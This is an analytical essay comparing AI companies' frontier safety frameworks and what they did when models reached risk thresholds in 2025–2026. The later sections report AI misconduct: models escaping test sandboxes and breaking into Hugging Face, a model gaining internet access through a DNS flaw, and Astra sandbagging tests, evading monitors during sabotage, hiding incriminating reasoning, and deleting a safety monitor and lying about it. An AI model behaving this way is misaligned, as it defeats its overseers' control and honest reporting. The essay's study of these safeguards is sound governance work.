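Anthropic was the first to loosen its schedule, moving from three months to six in October 2024 because the shorter interval had led its teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. It kept the fourfold rule but dropped the sixfold safety margin, saying that nobody could yet say with confidence how large it should be, which was probably also true in 2023. Without the margin, a reader could no longer work out whether testing at every fourfold rise would catch a dangerous model in time. Instead, Anthropic required informal estimates of how further scaling would change a model's results, and an argument that the model was far enough from each threshold.

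Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, has no compute rule. Anthropic is now scheduled to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of concluding that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks from automated research or from misaligned behaviour.

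OpenAI dropped its twofold rule in April 2025. Version 2 of its framework ties testing to deployments: new frontier models planned for release, agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only OpenAI's staff use them, major changes in how customers can use a model, and updates that are unexpectedly capable. OpenAI had a good reason to rely less on compute, because advances in reasoning had made it possible to improve models without much new training, and a rule based on compute would miss some of those gains. To keep up with more frequent releases, it introduced automated tests, called scalable evaluations, with scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, can follow.

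This explains why OpenAI added a trigger for each release, but not why it removed the training trigger. Under version 2, OpenAI tests a model during development only if its forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release. In 2023, a doubling of effective compute triggered testing, whatever the forecast.

The Next Web reports that in August 2026 OpenAI made continuous monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing. Monitoring can catch a model misbehaving between scheduled tests. It does not measure what an attacker could do with the model, so it can't replace the tests.

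### Oversight inside the company

Rivals mostly did not copy Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, whose quarterly reports had to note any deficiencies explicitly. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on having an executive in charge of risk, and gave Anthropic 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% each for mentioning a related role without describing it, and the remaining companies scored at or near zero.

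The officer is less independent than the score suggests. Under version 3.4, the officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, interprets the policy, oversees its implementation and receives reports of violations. The officer therefore has to judge whether releases they approved broke the rules. Anthropic has partly addressed this by letting staff report violations to at least one executive who does not work under the officer, and by requiring that a board member be among the recipients when a complaint concerns the officer's own conduct. The policy also bars Anthropic from imposing non-disparagement agreements that would stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

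OpenAI gave the comparable work to its Safety Advisory Group, whose members serve one-year terms. In 2023 a Preparedness team did the testing and wrote the monthly reports, but OpenAI did not assign that team any tasks by name in version 2.

That omission mattered in the summer of 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and spread its work across other groups. OpenAI denies this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Even if the report is right, disbanding the team broke no rule in OpenAI's framework, because version 2 never required the company to keep it.

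OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but OpenAI does not need its approval first. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy before they take effect. On ordinary releases, though, it is no stronger than OpenAI's, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide and then inform the board and the Trust.

Google DeepMind has become less specific about oversight. An earlier version of its framework named the councils that would review its response to a dangerous model, while a later one refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The company may still use the same councils, and the general wording means it doesn't have to revise the framework whenever it reorganises. But outsiders can no longer tell from the framework which body accepts a safety case. G42, by contrast, set up a governance board for its frontier models.

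Most frameworks also leave out internal audit. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve companies zero on involving internal auditors. They argue that internal audit helps stop commercial pressure from overriding safety in other industries, and that its absence may matter more as models improve and competition grows.

### Outside tests and audits

OpenAI's 2023 plan for independent audits was the strongest promise of outside checking among the three leading companies. Auditors would either reproduce the tests or review the method. The Safety Advisory Group would decide how often audits took place, and the chief executive or the board could request one at any time. The plan went further than Anthropic's first policy, but OpenAI was less sure that it could deliver. In both of its worked examples, the audit takes place only if "qualified and effective auditors can be found".

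Version 2 has no such audit. OpenAI will work with third parties to test a model if it decides the model needs deeper testing and outside testing is "available and feasible". Similar conditions apply to outside testers' attacks on its safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group "may opt" for independent expert opinion. Only the security controls for High models still require regular independent audits.

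The change has some merit, because few organisations can test a frontier model properly and a compulsory audit by an unqualified firm could give false comfort. OpenAI could have addressed this by keeping the requirement and publishing a notice whenever it failed to find a qualified auditor. Under the current wording, outsiders can't tell whether a release went without an outside test because it didn't need one or because OpenAI didn't want one.

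G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance, which also goes beyond Anthropic's first policy. Anthropic's current policy calls for a third-party review about once a year. The reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedural commitments, such as producing a report on time, but not whether the report reached the right conclusion.

### Who may change the policy

All twelve companies in METR's comparison say they will update their frameworks. The binding test depends on whether a company must publicly amend its policy before departing from it.

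| Framework | Who proposes a change | Who decides | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | Not stated | Board, after consulting the Trust | New text before the change takes effect |
| Anthropic 3.4 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, in consultation with the Trust | New text on or before the effective date, with a record of the differences |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Any team, with evidence for and against | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; board can reverse | None promised |
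| OpenAI, version 2 | Not stated | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; board can reverse | None promised |

OpenAI copied the form of Anthropic's amendment rule but not its most useful feature, a promise to publish changes before acting on them, though it has published both versions of its framework. Its 2023 framework required proposals to include the evidence against them, a good idea that Anthropic did not have, but that evidence went only to people inside OpenAI.

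Anthropic's rule requires it to publish changes to its policy, but it can do so on the day they take effect. In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, the company excluded more insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. Anthropic published this argument too late for readers to influence the decision.

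In 2024 Anthropic also narrowed what counts as an amendment. Under version 1.0 the warning tests were part of the policy, so the company had to go through its board to replace one that proved too cautious. Version 2.0 took the tests out of the policy, partly because they changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Anthropic can now replace tests faster, with either better or weaker ones.

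Anthropic's change log gives reasons for most of its revisions, though their quality varies. The entry for version 2.0 is more than a page long, while the one for the complete rewrite of February 2026 is two sentences and a link to the announcement. The entry for version 3.1 describes the revisions as "mostly clarificatory" but also mentions "some substantive changes" in the threshold for automated research.

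The log in OpenAI's version 2 lists twelve changes, including a lower priority for safety drills, which the 2023 text recommended at least once a year. It omits three of the most important cuts: the twofold testing rule, compulsory audits and the monthly report to the board.

Stelling and colleagues argue that without a change log and stated reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening. xAI gave no public explanation when it dropped the thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded, so readers could only guess whether it had found them unsound or inconvenient.

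OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it "expect[ed]" to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. In September 2026 it rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks with version 2 still in force. This broke no commitment, because OpenAI had stated only an expectation. It did commit to reviewing the framework at least once a year, but it need not change the text as a result, and outsiders cannot tell whether a review took place.

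### Anthropic's Risk Reports and roadmaps

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause and offered more disclosure in return. It presented the new Risk Reports as an extension of a May 2025 report on its safeguards, which it had found useful internally and for explaining risks to the public.

A Risk Report covers every publicly available model and some that only Anthropic's staff use, including any that do large-scale research without supervision. For each type of danger, Anthropic has to describe the model's abilities, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. It then has to explain why the benefits justify that risk. Each report also lists the safeguards Anthropic has changed, the goals it has missed and the new models it has begun using internally since the previous report.

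The duty to publish does well against the five features of a binding clause. A date triggers it, it requires a document, its wording is firm, and anyone can check whether the report has appeared. In 2023 Anthropic promised to publish test results only "where possible". However, the duty doesn't restrain what Anthropic builds. Anthropic can depart from the safeguards described in a report and still comply with the policy if it tracks the change and reports it later, though it should make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

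Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research, and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version couldn't judge its conclusions. The redaction condition makes sense because any outside expert can review an open report. Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions are heavy enough to meet it. The Trust can also request a review, which may be private, at any time.

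Reviewers may have no financial stake in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff, and the Trust must approve them. They see everything except material that Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings within 30 days, and may not stop them from criticising the report or the company's conduct. No rival's framework of 2023 or 2024 gave an outsider this much access. But the policy does not require Anthropic to act on a bad review.

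Anthropic probably met the first condition in November 2026, when it told securities regulators that it had reached the automated research threshold. This is disputable because it did not base that conclusion on its current models, while the definition of "highly capable" concerns a particular model. A table in the policy adds to the confusion by listing externally reviewed Risk Reports among Anthropic's plans at this threshold without mentioning redactions. A footnote describes the table as only a summary of commitments made elsewhere, so the narrower rule presumably applies.

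The other new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to develop a method of attacking Anthropic's own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic calls these public goals, not hard commitments. It will report whether it met them, keep old roadmaps online and "strive to avoid" lowering goals merely because it could not reach them. The roadmap's wording is therefore not binding, but a missed goal would be easy to spot and embarrassing for Anthropic.

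### Whether rivals have equivalents

OpenAI copied an earlier generation of Anthropic's reports. In October 2024 Anthropic introduced Capability Reports, on what a model can do, and Safeguard Reports, on how well the protections work. Six months later OpenAI adopted Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports, stating in a footnote that this "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". OpenAI's 2023 framework had credited other organisations with publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, but it linked to the ARC Evals outline rather than to Anthropic's policy.

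The borrowed reports serve much the same purpose at both companies, giving decision-makers evidence about a model and its safeguards before a release. OpenAI added that the Safeguards Report should state the remaining risk and any notable limits of the evidence. OpenAI does not promise to publish either report in full, but for major releases it will publish the scope of its testing, the results in each category and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where needed.

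That is OpenAI's nearest counterpart to a Risk Report, but it is tied to releases rather than a fixed schedule, so a long gap between major releases could mean a long gap between disclosures. It also covers one model at a time, whereas Anthropic has to assess the combined risk from its models, including some it hasn't released. In 2023, more than two years before Anthropic published its roadmap, OpenAI planned an internal "preparedness roadmap" to give itself time to prepare safeguards, but Version 2 does not mention it.

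OpenAI wrote version 2 of its framework ten months before Anthropic announced Risk Reports, so leaving them out can't have been a rejection. Google DeepMind had only seven weeks to respond to Anthropic's rewrite before its own latest revision. There is too little evidence about the remaining companies to tell whether any has adopted regular reports on its overall risk, outside review of those reports, or public safety goals. If the Capability Reports are a guide, rivals may copy Risk Reports more readily than outside review, since a company can write reports without giving anyone else access to its models.

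## What companies did when models reached their thresholds

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have each announced that a model had reached, or might have reached, a threshold in their frameworks. What they did next can be compared with what the texts required, but it is imperfect evidence of how binding the rules are. A company may act cautiously without any rule requiring it, perhaps because it fears regulators or bad publicity. It may also break a strict rule without outsiders noticing, because it runs the tests and keeps most of the results private. The most useful cases are those in which a company named the clause it was following and following it put the company at a disadvantage.

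### Biological thresholds in 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the lower weapons threshold. Version 2.2 of the RSP treated a threshold as crossed if Anthropic could not rule it out, so the policy required the activation. The safeguards were ready at release, so the pause condition was never triggered.

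Weight security is the doubtful part of this case. Anthropic relaxed the ASL-3 security standard on insiders only about a week before it first had to meet that standard. It said a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause mass misuse. That is plausible, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the earlier standard. It didn't break a promise, because it publicly amended the policy first.

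The safeguards on use are better evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 rules. This is the company's own account of its motives, but customers do encounter the classifiers. ASL-3 was a limited test of the policy, however, because Anthropic said it had met the standard alone and at reasonable cost. It dropped its commitment to pause before it reached the levels where it expected compliance to be very hard.

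In June 2025, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching its High threshold in biology and described the safeguards it was preparing. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, and treated it as High in biology. This was again a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that the product had reached the threshold. OpenAI gave later models the same rating, and it reported in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it was releasing the model with the same biological safeguards as GPT-5.

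OpenAI's framework required less of it than Anthropic's policy did. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release once a model has reached High. If a model only "appears likely" to cross a threshold, OpenAI promises to start work on the safeguards but not to have them in place. The framework leaves the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold to "holistic judgment", and it has no rule that an uncertain case counts as a crossing. OpenAI therefore did more than its framework required when it treated an uncertain case as High. Anthropic had done much the same two months earlier because a clause in its policy required it to, and OpenAI had not copied that clause.

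### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card, OpenAI predicted that its models would soon reach its High threshold for cyberattacks. Bloomberg Government reported that by December 2025 the company was planning as though each new model might do so. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cyberattacks. OpenAI gave the rating as a precaution and wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

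Under the framework, OpenAI could not release a High model without safeguards, as Fortune (2026) noted when the model came out. OpenAI added safeguards against misuse. It trained the model to refuse clearly malicious tasks, such as stealing credentials, according to *Cyber Safety*, its guide for developers. Classifiers also look for signs of suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cyber skills.

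The dispute concerns a different requirement. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards its framework requires against a model that deceives people, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. According to Fortune (2026), the group claimed that this broke a California law that obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI replied that these safeguards are needed only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this condition did not apply. It also conceded that its wording was "ambiguous".

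The clause is in a table with separate columns for risks and safeguards. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column, where OpenAI describes a model that can work alone for long periods and get past its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) "for large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. Read literally, the table supports the Midas Project on this point. OpenAI can answer that the risk column describes what the safeguards are for, and that they would have little purpose for a model that can't act alone for long.

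Read literally, however, the table requires the safeguard for large-scale use inside OpenAI, not for release to customers. Showing a breach would require knowing how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model and under what protection, and only OpenAI knows that. The complaint is reasonable, but the public evidence doesn't settle it.

OpenAI gave its narrower reading of the clause in the safety report it published with the model and did not change the framework, so readers learned of this interpretation only after the company had acted on it. Since May 2026, a similar complaint under the California law would presumably have to identify a breach of the Frontier Governance Framework instead.

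The argument returned in July 2026, after another OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines. The model's escape from its sandbox closely resembled the danger in the table's risk column. The incident doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its rule in February, because it involved a different model. It also doesn't clearly show that OpenAI broke the rule in July, because the clause covers large-scale internal deployment and may not cover a test.

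According to OpenAI's later account, before the incident it had concentrated its monitoring on staff use and its main reinforcement learning runs, and had not applied it to everything that used tools (OpenAI). OpenAI also believes that the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the breach (OpenAI), but it hadn't applied them to the activity that went wrong.

### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

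Other companies have given outsiders less to compare. Google DeepMind mostly reported warnings in 2025. In its published evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reported that the model had passed the early-warning line for the lower cyber threshold without reaching the threshold itself, and said it would test more often and bring its safeguards forward. In August 2025 it reported a similar warning for weapons with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. A buffer is meant to give this kind of early warning, but Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before it published the model card, so people could use the model before anyone outside the company could read the findings.

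xAI's removal of the thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded, which Stelling and colleagues reported, is the clearest case of a finding without a consequence. The thresholds were in a draft that was not yet in force, so xAI broke no binding clause. Its conduct still counts against the draft as evidence of commitment, because the thresholds disappeared the first time they would have mattered.

Meta's "uniquely enable" test could exempt a dangerous model without any public sign, so outsiders might be unable to tell whether a company was following the rule or ignoring it.

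### Astra and the duty to halt

GPT-6 Astra is the hardest test of any framework so far because it reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, at which the company's framework calls for a halt in development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. For models "forecasted to reach" Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards during development but doesn't mention a halt.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding | What version 2 required | What OpenAI did |
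|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out Critical | Extra safeguards for a forecast; a halt if the model had reached the level | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls and continued the rest |
| 18 August | Astra might be Critical | The same | Kept many tasks paused and its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | No formal finding yet | The same | Restarted the large run |
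| 1 September | Critical | A halt until it had specified safeguards; sufficient safeguards during development | Declared the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Critical | Sufficient safeguards before release | Began the release, with limits on advanced cyber work |

OpenAI reached its conclusion on the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, and announced it on 7 August. It listed stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, better encryption of the weights, and monitoring whenever Astra acted as an agent. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

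OpenAI added safeguards but didn't halt, which is the word its framework uses for a model at Critical. On 18 August it reported that some Astra training and evaluation already met the new requirements, while a significant number of other tasks were still waiting. It was sensibly moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

OpenAI could argue that the halt did not apply in August, because it had not yet formally found Astra to be Critical, and that the safeguards were in place when it made that finding on 1 September. This fits the text, but it means that a company could avoid a halt by finishing its safeguards before its assessment. Under the burden of proof in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model in this state would have counted as over the threshold from the first day.

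The other defence is that OpenAI had specified its safeguards by 7 August, when it published the list of controls, so any halt ended almost as soon as it began. On this view, the partial pause was stricter than the rule. Outsiders cannot check whether the list amounted to a Critical standard, because OpenAI had not published one. Within a few weeks, the company wrote the standard, judged it high enough and decided which work met it.

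I would not call this a clear breach. The rule was probably meant to prevent OpenAI from developing such a model without adequate protection, and OpenAI accepted delays to keep to that purpose. But it did not do what most readers would have expected from the words "halt further development".

OpenAI deserves credit for the finding. One of the two routes to the Critical threshold requires exploits in "many" well-protected systems, and the evidence OpenAI published on 1 September was narrower. Astra had built one chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. In a separate benchmark, it found and used two unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI could have argued that two kinds of target are not "many", but it applied the threshold anyway, so vague wording does not always work in a company's favour.

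### Whether Astra's safeguards were enough

The framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards met this standard. It limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. It also accepted that the safeguards may stop other users' legitimate tasks, some of them unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports. The first customers were a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

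OpenAI published some figures to support its judgment. In its tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve got past the model's own refusals, though OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring as further safeguards. In its framework, OpenAI also promises to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but the announcement doesn't give one for refusals, so readers can't tell whether 91.5% was a pass.

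To test for danger from the model itself, OpenAI gave both models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach, and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported findings that make this result less reassuring. Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which Astra had been told to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise broke security restrictions less often than Sol.

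The framework covers this situation only loosely. If a model at High or Critical can undermine its safeguards, the suggested response is to make the case for those safeguards robust to that ability. OpenAI's case for release relied partly on monitoring Astra's reasoning, so the clause seems to apply. But the clause appears under the heading "potential response", and OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the full Safeguards Report, where it would have addressed the problem. OpenAI disclosed a serious weakness without being forced to by a competitor or regulator, but outsiders still can't check whether it met its own standard.

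In October OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The incident shows that Astra's clean record in the August tests did not carry over to all of its later work, which gives some reason to doubt the safeguards. But the framework requires only that safeguards be sufficient against severe harm, and one incident doesn't show that they weren't.

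OpenAI reportedly disbanded its Preparedness team, though the company denies it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) dates the disbanding to July, just before the Astra findings. If the report is right, OpenAI carried out its most important assessment so far without the team it had created for such work.

### Pauses that followed security incidents

OpenAI paused some work in the summer of 2026 for reasons unrelated to a threshold. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly and reviewed the other tasks one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, including some training of Astra.

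OpenAI made clear in its post of 1 September that the two-week pause followed the breach. Readers could easily have taken the pause for a response to the Critical finding, because OpenAI announced it on 18 August in the same post as its measures for Astra. The hold on the largest planned training run, which was for future versions of Astra, is harder to classify because OpenAI kept the run waiting while it raised security standards for reasons that included both the breach and the model's abilities.

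Version 2 required only a review of the safeguards after the breach, not a pause. OpenAI did more than required, and did so again in September. A model in training used a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home.

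The September stop was broader than anything OpenAI did on finding that Astra might be Critical. An escape exposes a specific security gap, which gives a company an obvious reason to stop until the gap is closed. After a threshold finding, a company can more easily persuade itself to continue because the concern is harm that hasn't happened yet. Thresholds were supposed to make companies act before an incident, but the incidents led to the fuller stops.

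OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, IT Home reports. It has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards (OpenAI). If that model is at the Critical level, like its predecessor, the framework's release rule may have required the delay.

Anthropic also paused some work after security incidents in 2026. These pauses were voluntary too, because its policy no longer contained a general commitment to pause. When it postponed a training run in November, by Amodei's account no incident had prompted the delay and no clause required it. Their frameworks alone would have suggested the opposite of what the two companies did. OpenAI, whose framework included a halt, slowed down in August, while Anthropic, which had removed its pause commitment, postponed a training run.

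### What became of OpenAI's rewrite

In August, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework that was meant to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment. At the start of December it had apparently not published a new version, though it had published several related documents that are easy to mistake for one.

OpenAI's September post on safety cases offered only early guidelines. Its Model Spec, updated on 29 October, describes how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the new version is organised around five values, and OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully reflect it. The Model Spec sets no capability thresholds and doesn't replace the Preparedness Framework.

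OpenAI's post of 18 November on managing risk from training to deployment gives the fullest account of current practice. The company now believes that it should train frontier models without live internet access. It has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the research environment, and it relies on containment most during training, when it knows least about a model's aims. These measures address the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed, and a new framework would probably include them. Until it does, OpenAI can change them without following the framework's amendment procedure.

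Two proposals from late November suggest what new thresholds might look like. On 22 November Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures, where lower numbers mean better prediction. The Vanguard USA reports logarithmic scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. He wants developers to commit to common limits until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning.

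A limit of this kind would have a clearer trigger than "many hardened real-world critical systems", and a company could track it throughout training. The consequence would also be clear, since development would stop at the limit. But Pachocki offered it as a shared rule, and no other developer had agreed to it when he published the idea.

On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and Brockman built on this idea by proposing industry-wide limits (Ziua News, *OpenAI propune limite pentru dezvoltarea superinteligenței artificiale*, 2026). They argued that common standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind, and acknowledged that OpenAI's own pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage (People Matters, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*). Neither proposal commits OpenAI to stop on its own at a limit. Version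 2 is still the only published text that does, and OpenAI has yet to write down its Critical standard.
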